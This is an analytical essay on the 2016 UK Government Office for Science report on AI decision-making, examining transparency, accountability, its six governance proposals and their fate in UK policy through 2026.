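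An executive can reasonably answer for using a system they do not understand, provided they had the power to demand evidence about it. Executives still control the choices that matter: whether to buy the system, what tests it must pass, which decisions it may influence and when to switch it off. If a supplier refuses to provide enough information for those choices, the executive can refuse to buy. Oswald and colleagues suggest that police forces decide beforehand whether they need rights to inspect and change the code, and check whether they have an expert who can explain the tool.

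The reply works for accountability but not necessarily for compensation. Liability insurance normally pays only what the policyholder legally owes. In the robot case the makers might owe nothing, and then neither a named executive nor an insurance policy would compensate the family. Parliament could close that gap by imposing strict liability or requiring insurance that pays out regardless of who was at fault. The Law Commission warns that legal uncertainty can make suitable insurance hard to get, so Walport's remedy may depend on settling the law first.

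### Four obstacles to transparency

Many experts told Walport that accountability requires transparency. To judge whether an organisation used an algorithm responsibly, outsiders need to know which algorithm it used, with what parameters and data, and for what purpose. Walport accepted transparency as an aim but saw four practical difficulties.

People need technical skill to understand what an organisation discloses. HART contains more than 4.2 million decision points, each depending on those before it. Oswald and colleagues say that Durham could publish them all, but that fully understanding them would take a huge amount of time and effort.

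Organisations may also have security or commercial reasons for secrecy. The Law Commission discusses the Wisconsin case of *State v Loomis*, in which a judge based a sentence partly on a risk score from COMPAS, a tool whose method was a trade secret. The offender argued that this violated his right to due process. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge, partly because the score was not the sole basis for the sentence and drew on public data and his own answers, which he could check.

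Disclosing how an algorithm works can help people to game it. After Google published its original method for ranking web pages, spammers paid each other for links, which made the rankings less useful. This is a good reason to hide signals that people can easily fake, but a poor reason to hide a factor such as age, which a claimant cannot change.

Walport thought the most fundamental difficulty was that publishing code does not prove that an organisation used it. Even if the organisation did use it, the program might behave unexpectedly on real data.

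### Proving that an agency kept to its rule

One possible solution is to demonstrate procedural regularity, which means that an agency applied the same announced rule consistently in every case. Walport gives the idea a single sentence and cites the computer scientist Joshua Kroll. Standard cryptography makes it possible without publishing the rule:

1. Before deciding any claims, the agency puts its rule and a long random number in a file. It runs the file through a hash function, which converts any file into a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can feasibly recover the rule from the code, and the agency cannot feasibly create a different file with the same code.
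2. For each claim, the agency makes a similar code from the claimant's data, the result and another random number, and gives this code to the claimant.
3. If a claimant complains, the agency gives the original files to an independent auditor, who recalculates the codes. If they match, the agency has not altered the rule or the record.
4. The auditor runs the rule on the claimant's data. If the result matches the recorded one, the agency applied its rule in that case.
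5. The auditor repeats the check on other claims to see whether the agency treated everyone by the same rule.

More advanced methods, called zero-knowledge proofs, can prove this to the public without revealing the rule, even to an auditor. If the rule involves chance, the agency must also fix its random numbers in advance, or it could keep drawing until it got the answer it wanted. A program that keeps learning needs a new code for every version.

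This largely solves the problem of proving what an agency ran, while protecting trade secrets and making gaming harder. It does not show that the rule is fair. An agency whose rule refused every applicant from one postcode would pass. The check also cannot detect false data. If the agency's records wrongly give a claimant £20,000 in savings, the auditor will still confirm that the agency applied the rule correctly.

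### What a refused claimant loses

Because of such limits, Walport thought that studying an algorithm together with its data was more informative than studying it alone, and that including the people who work with it was better still. The university's program could use the same learning method on fair or prejudiced records, and only someone who examined the data could tell the difference. People matter because they choose how to use the results. In early results from Durham, custody officers' own forecasts agreed with HART's only 55.5% of the time, so its effect depended heavily on whether officers followed its forecasts or their own. People also change the data. Google's estimates of flu outbreaks, which were based on internet searches, went wrong when news coverage prompted healthy people to search for flu.

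Walport concludes that trying to understand specific decisions "may be less productive" than examining the process and its outcomes. There is a good case for this, because bias usually shows up only across many decisions. An official who examined flagged claims one at a time might never notice that 85% of the flagged claims were honest. Outcomes can also be measured even when a system is too opaque to explain.

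But a woman who is refused a benefit needs to know what happened in her case. She can't tell from good overall results whether the benefits office had the wrong income for her or considered something irrelevant. Public bodies must consider all the relevant factors and no irrelevant ones, and the Law Commission points out that it may be hard to show an opaque system did so. Where the law requires reasons, they should let her understand the decision and judge whether she can challenge it. Walport says that public trust requires effective ways to challenge decisions and appropriate redress, which are difficult to use without that information.

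A benefits claimant may not need a full account of how the system works. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute described counterfactual explanations to the Commons committee. These tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another result, for example that a rejected loan would have been approved if their income had been £15,000 higher. If the benefits office told the claimant that it would have paid her had she lived alone, and she does live alone, she could point out the mistake. She would still need evidence about the system as a whole to establish whether the rule was lawful. Walport is right that outcomes matter, but people also need reasons for the decisions made about them.

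### How far the Recording Standard gets

Britain's main attempt to make public bodies' use of algorithms transparent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government introduced in November 2021. Public bodies use its template to explain publicly how and why they use algorithmic tools. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that publication became mandatory in 2025 for central government departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers). By April 2026 the government had published 125 records.

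The Standard best addresses the need for technical skill. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, each record has a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed section for experts. A claimant can learn from the summary that a department uses a tool on claims like hers, and a specialist can examine the more detailed description.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* addresses secrecy and gaming by letting departments withhold information where disclosure might harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. These exemptions are sensible, but they are likely to apply to policing and fraud detection, where mistakes can be especially harmful. The Standard does even less to prove what a department ran, since each record is the department's own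 description. Including a hash of the system's files in each record would help, if auditors could later inspect those files.

Coverage is also incomplete. The government met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every tool it had identified as in scope that March, but the target covered only departments, not their associated public bodies. Elsewhere in the public sector, the government encourages organisations to publish records but does not require it. A local police force could therefore adopt a tool like HART today without publishing a record.

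## Proposals for governance and the report's influence on UK policy

In 2016, people were discussing remedies other than disclosure. The Government Office for Science lists six, which Walport attributes to "various authors and industry groups". He thought all six worth further study but recommended none.

### Six ideas that Walport listed without adopting

Certification would apply to the people who create algorithms, perhaps modelled on the chartered professions. A professional body would set exams and rules of conduct, as accountancy bodies do, and could expel members who broke the rules. But a careful developer's work can still do harm when others use it. A lender might buy a program from one company and train it on data from another. Researchers from Nottingham and Oxford told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that, with off-the-shelf software, there may be no one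 who ever sees the code and the data together.

A code of conduct would cover how organisations use AI, regardless of who built it. The government already had one for its own analysts, the Data Science Ethical Framework of May 2016. By 2018 technology companies, engineers and researchers had all published their own principles, and officials told the committee they hoped the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) would help these to "coalesce around one set of standards". Nesta doubted that private initiatives would have enough power to deal with serious problems.

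Ethical review boards would weigh the harms and benefits of particular uses of AI, much as a hospital's research ethics committee considers a drug trial before it starts. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told MPs that the boards could also publish their deliberations. The trade association techUK warned that the boards might be a burden for small firms.

Audits would examine how systems behave. The Centre for Intelligent Sensing, a university research group, suggested that auditors give a system data about fictitious people and vary the details. To test the university admissions program in Walport's example of bias, an auditor could submit 1,000 invented applications twice, changing only the school. If the program accepted 400 with one school and 340 with the other, the school alone would explain the difference. Walport wanted an "agreed approach" to auditing. Without one, a firm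 could choose a test it will pass. For instance, a program might accept equal shares of applicants from two schools but reject far more of the able applicants from one of them. Programs that keep learning would also need repeated audits, since they may not stay unbiased.

An ombudsman would support citizens who challenge an organisation's use of machine learning. Ombudsmen usually investigate complaints free of charge, and can ask for files that a rejected applicant would never see. However, they depend on complaints, and the committee pointed out that people can't easily object to an automated decision they don't know about. Audits could find an unfair pattern before anyone complained.

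The remaining idea was to clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. Victims would then know whom to sue, and companies would know what to insure against.

### Public trust and the Warnock model

Walport believed that people would not accept AI unless they trusted it, and that trust comes mainly from public dialogue. His model was the inquiry into in-vitro fertilisation and embryo research led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. A 1990 law created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses clinics and research. In Walport's account, by making the public's moral views central, the inquiry helped to design a regulator that kept public acceptance while letting research continue.

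Warnock's committee proposed that embryo research should stop 14 days after fertilisation, even though people still disagreed about the embryo's moral status. Scientists could follow this limit and inspectors could check it. People who disagree about what makes an algorithm fair might likewise accept a definite rule, such as a ban on refusing anyone a benefit without an official's review.

But embryo research took place in a small number of laboratories, which made licensing practical. A licensing authority for AI would have to deal with everything from spam filters to criminal sentencing. The Warnock process was also slow, taking about six years from the inquiry's report to the Act. The same delay after Walport's report would have lasted until November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

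The inquiry was also less of a public dialogue than Walport implies, because its appointed members took evidence and then reached their own conclusions. By 2016 the polling company Ipsos MORI had carried out two public engagement exercises, one on machine learning and one on data science. Walport wanted further debate on how to treat different kinds of mistake, how to understand decisions based on probabilities, and how far to trust decisions made without AI or against its advice.

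He also set five minimum conditions for keeping public trust:

- correctly identifying AI's harmful effects;
- formal ways for citizens to challenge decisions, which work as intended;
- appropriate redress;
- clear accountability;
- clear communication of AI's substantial benefits to society.

The last condition differs from the others because accurate information about benefits can help people judge whether a risk is worth taking, but does not make a system safer or fairer. Walport himself wrote that trust depends on trustworthiness. The list also requires someone to identify harm, but does not require anyone to stop it.

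Several of the six ideas are obvious ways to meet these conditions. Audits could find harm, an ombudsman could help people challenge decisions, and liability rules could provide redress. Yet Walport treated the conditions as essential and the ideas only as worth considering. He left the choice to a study of data governance by the British Academy and the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. He wrote that the study "should offer the clearest indication of the right way forward".

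### The ICO's borrowed definition

The clearest evidence that the report influenced later official work is the Information Commissioner's Office's use of its definition of AI. In *Big data, artificial intelligence, machine learning and data protection* (2017), the ICO called the report a "handy introduction" and quoted the broader of its two definitions, the analysis of data to model the world and predict events. The ICO conceded that this "may not sound very different from standard methods of data analysis", but added that AI programs learn from data and adapt their outputs. This distinction is weaker than it seems, because a line fitted to a hospital's admissions also changes when new figures are added.

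This borrowing had little practical effect. The ICO described its paper as a contribution to discussion, not guidance or a code of practice, so no organisation had to change anything because of Walport's definition. The paper's discussion of the opacity of deep learning, a few pages later, relied on an article in *Nature*.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee didn't use the definition either in its 2018 report on algorithms. None of that report's about 300 footnotes cites Walport's report. The committee took its description of AI from evidence that the think tank Transpolitica had given to an earlier inquiry. It did cite the ICO's paper, but for a point about discrimination in online advertising.

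UKAuthority's article on the government's 2018 reply to the committee, *Government swerves MPs call for algorithm list*, mentioned that Walport had warned in early 2017 about biases creeping into algorithms. This is evidence that the trade press remembered his views on the subject, but not that ministers acted on what he had written.

### From the academies' study to the CDEI

The report may also have influenced policy indirectly, through the academies' study, but this link is less certain. Two months after Walport deferred to that study, the government did too. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, the government's reply of 16 January 2017 to the committee's report on robotics and AI answered the call for an ethics council and an AI commission by pointing to the academies' work. The study's co-chairs welcomed the signal that ministers would draw on expert advice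 (Royal Society, 2017).

Ministers may have been following their scientific adviser, but they could have learned about the study without him. The Royal Society (2016) said on 12 October, four weeks before Walport's report came out, that the study was already under way.

The academies published their findings on 29 June 2017. They concluded that the existing rules for data could not keep up with technology, and called for a new independent body to oversee a common framework (British Academy, *New governance needed for data use in 21st Century*, 2017). Research Professional News reports that Matt Hancock, who had written the foreword to Walport's report, backed an ethics body on BBC radio the same day. On 22 November the government announced the CDEI, with £9 million of funding, to advise it on the ethical use of data and AI. The legal scholar Genevra Richardson, who co-chaired the study, presented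 the centre as following the academies' recommendations (Richardson, in *Data management and use*).

MPs were less impressed with the study, and in May 2018 the Commons committee wrote that it had "rehearsed important principles around data protection" but had not tackled algorithms more generally. This is a little harsh on the academies, whose proposal for an independent body resembled what MPs had wanted since 2016. The criticism is more damaging to Walport's plan, because he had left the question of how to govern AI to a study that was mainly about data, and by the committee's account the study didn't answer it.

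The committee also has a better claim than Walport to have prompted the CDEI. In February 2016, nine months before his report, it called for a Council of Data Ethics, and that spring the government agreed to create one. In October 2016 the committee repeated the call and asked for a standing Commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Walport knew about the proposal for a Council, because he cites it in a footnote to his idea of ethical review boards.

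The footnote also blurs the distinction between two institutions. The MPs wanted a national body to advise on general questions, such as how to balance privacy against public benefit, while Walport's review boards would judge particular uses of AI. The CDEI was much closer to what the MPs had asked for.

Without Walport's report, the academies would still have finished their study and the committee could have held the government to its promise. The report may have helped keep Hancock interested in the subject, though this is a guess.

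### Why the committee's list looks like Walport's

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's 2018 recommendations are the most likely place to find unacknowledged borrowing from the report. The committee asked the CDEI to evaluate codes and principles, audits, certification and ethics boards, and to advise which should come first. These are four of Walport's six ideas, with only liability and the ombudsman left out. An even closer match is the phrase "certification of algorithm developers", which the committee uses at one point, though it usually refers to certifying algorithms. Walport had proposed certifying developers, and none of the witnesses the committee quotes on certification had suggested it.

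Even so, the committee had other sources for every item. Nesta and the ICO had recommended principles or codes, Google and the Oxford Internet Institute had explained audits, the Alan Turing Institute had discussed certification, and the ICO had described ethics boards. Nesta and the Royal Society, which both gave evidence to the committee, had also hosted meetings that informed Walport's report. The two lists are probably similar because the committee and Walport had heard from many of the same people. The phrase about developers may just be a loose summary.

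*AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, is even harder to connect with Walport than the other parliamentary report of that spring. It proposed a code with five principles. AI should serve the common good, be intelligible and fair, and not reduce people's data rights or privacy. Citizens should have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside AI, and nobody should give it autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. Walport had suggested a code without saying what should be in it, so it is unclear from the principles whether the Lords took the idea from him.

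### What became of the six ideas

The government replied to the Commons committee on 10 September 2018. According to Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'*, it would not make an assessment of auditing tools the CDEI's first task, but it expected the centre to build on good practice, including codes of conduct and standards. It also gave no sign of planning a legally binding way to challenge algorithmic decisions. UKAuthority found that ministers neither agreed to nor refused the committee's request for a public list of important government algorithms.

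The CDEI worked on several of these subjects. In 2020 it recommended that public bodies be required to disclose their use of algorithms in significant decisions, a step towards the Recording Standard of 2021. It also published a plan for developing AI assurance, the tests and audits by which organisations show that their systems are trustworthy. But ministers never gave it the statutory basis they had promised, and in February 2024 they renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The CDEI could only advise, unlike the regulator that Warnock's inquiry led to, which could refuse licences.

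| Walport's idea | Position in late 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Certified creators | Not adopted | Voluntary certificates for data scientists, but no licence to practise |
| Code of conduct | Partly adopted | Ethical guidance for public servants, but no general code that binds companies |
| Clear liability | Partly adopted | Special rules for self-driving vehicles, and mostly ordinary law elsewhere |
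| Ombudsman | Not adopted | Existing ombudsmen and the ICO, within their usual remits |
| Ethical review boards | Partly adopted | Some local bodies, such as the West Midlands Police data ethics committee |
| Agreed audits | Partly adopted | Guidance and voluntary standards, but no general duty to use a common method |

The rules for self-driving vehicles come closest to what Walport had in mind. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless. This kind of insurance would help the family in the Law Commission's household robot example. Parliament could introduce it fairly easily for cars because drivers already had to be insured, whereas most other users of AI have no compulsory insurance that could be extended.

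The table does not show that Walport caused these developments. Professional certificates, ethics committees and audits all existed in other fields before 2016, and policymakers had many other reasons to try them on AI.

Britain has also avoided creating a single AI regulator. The Oxford Internet Institute had asked the Commons committee for an "AI Watchdog", but the Information Commissioner and the Royal Society preferred to leave AI to each sector's regulators. The government chose the sector-based approach in a 2023 white paper, which gave existing regulators five non-statutory principles to apply. Two of these, on accountability and on contesting decisions and getting redress, resemble Walport's minimum conditions, although such principles were common internationally by then.

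In July 2024 a new government promised to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a general AI bill. The bill closest to Walport's ideas was a 2023 private member's bill from Lord Holmes of Richmond, who had sat on the Lords AI committee. It would have created an AI authority, made businesses that use AI appoint a responsible officer and admit independent auditors, and required a long-term programme of public engagement. It passed the Lords but ran out of time before the 2024 election. Holmes reintroduced it in 2025, but it has not become law.

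### One expected future or five

For the 2016 report, GO-Science asked experts about the problems they could see and looked three to five years ahead, assuming that machine learning would simply become more widespread. It later took a different approach in *AI 2030 Scenarios*, which it developed around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The scenarios start from uncertainty about how capable AI would become, who would control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it and how well countries would cooperate.

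Different answers lead to five scenarios. In one, highly capable AI behaves unpredictably. In another, AI disrupts the workforce and provokes a public backlash. In a third, called the "Wild West", many groups misuse moderately capable systems. In a fourth, society depends on very advanced AI whose safety remains in doubt. In the last, AI disappoints the people who invested in it.

Policymakers can test a proposal against each future scenario. Certifying developers might work if a few companies build all the powerful systems, but in the Wild West scenario the people most likely to cause harm would never apply for a certificate. Liability rules would also work badly there, because victims might not find anyone to sue. An ombudsman would be useful in most of the scenarios, since even disappointing AI can unfairly reject a loan application. Walport asked for adaptable rules but did not test his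 six ideas this way.

GO-Science did not say how likely each scenario was, so a minister can learn from them that a policy might fail, but not how much to spend on preventing that. By late 2026 the scenario in which AI disappoints already looked improbable. The scenarios also cover such a wide range that they are difficult to prove wrong, while anyone could check Walport's narrower expectations against events by 2021.
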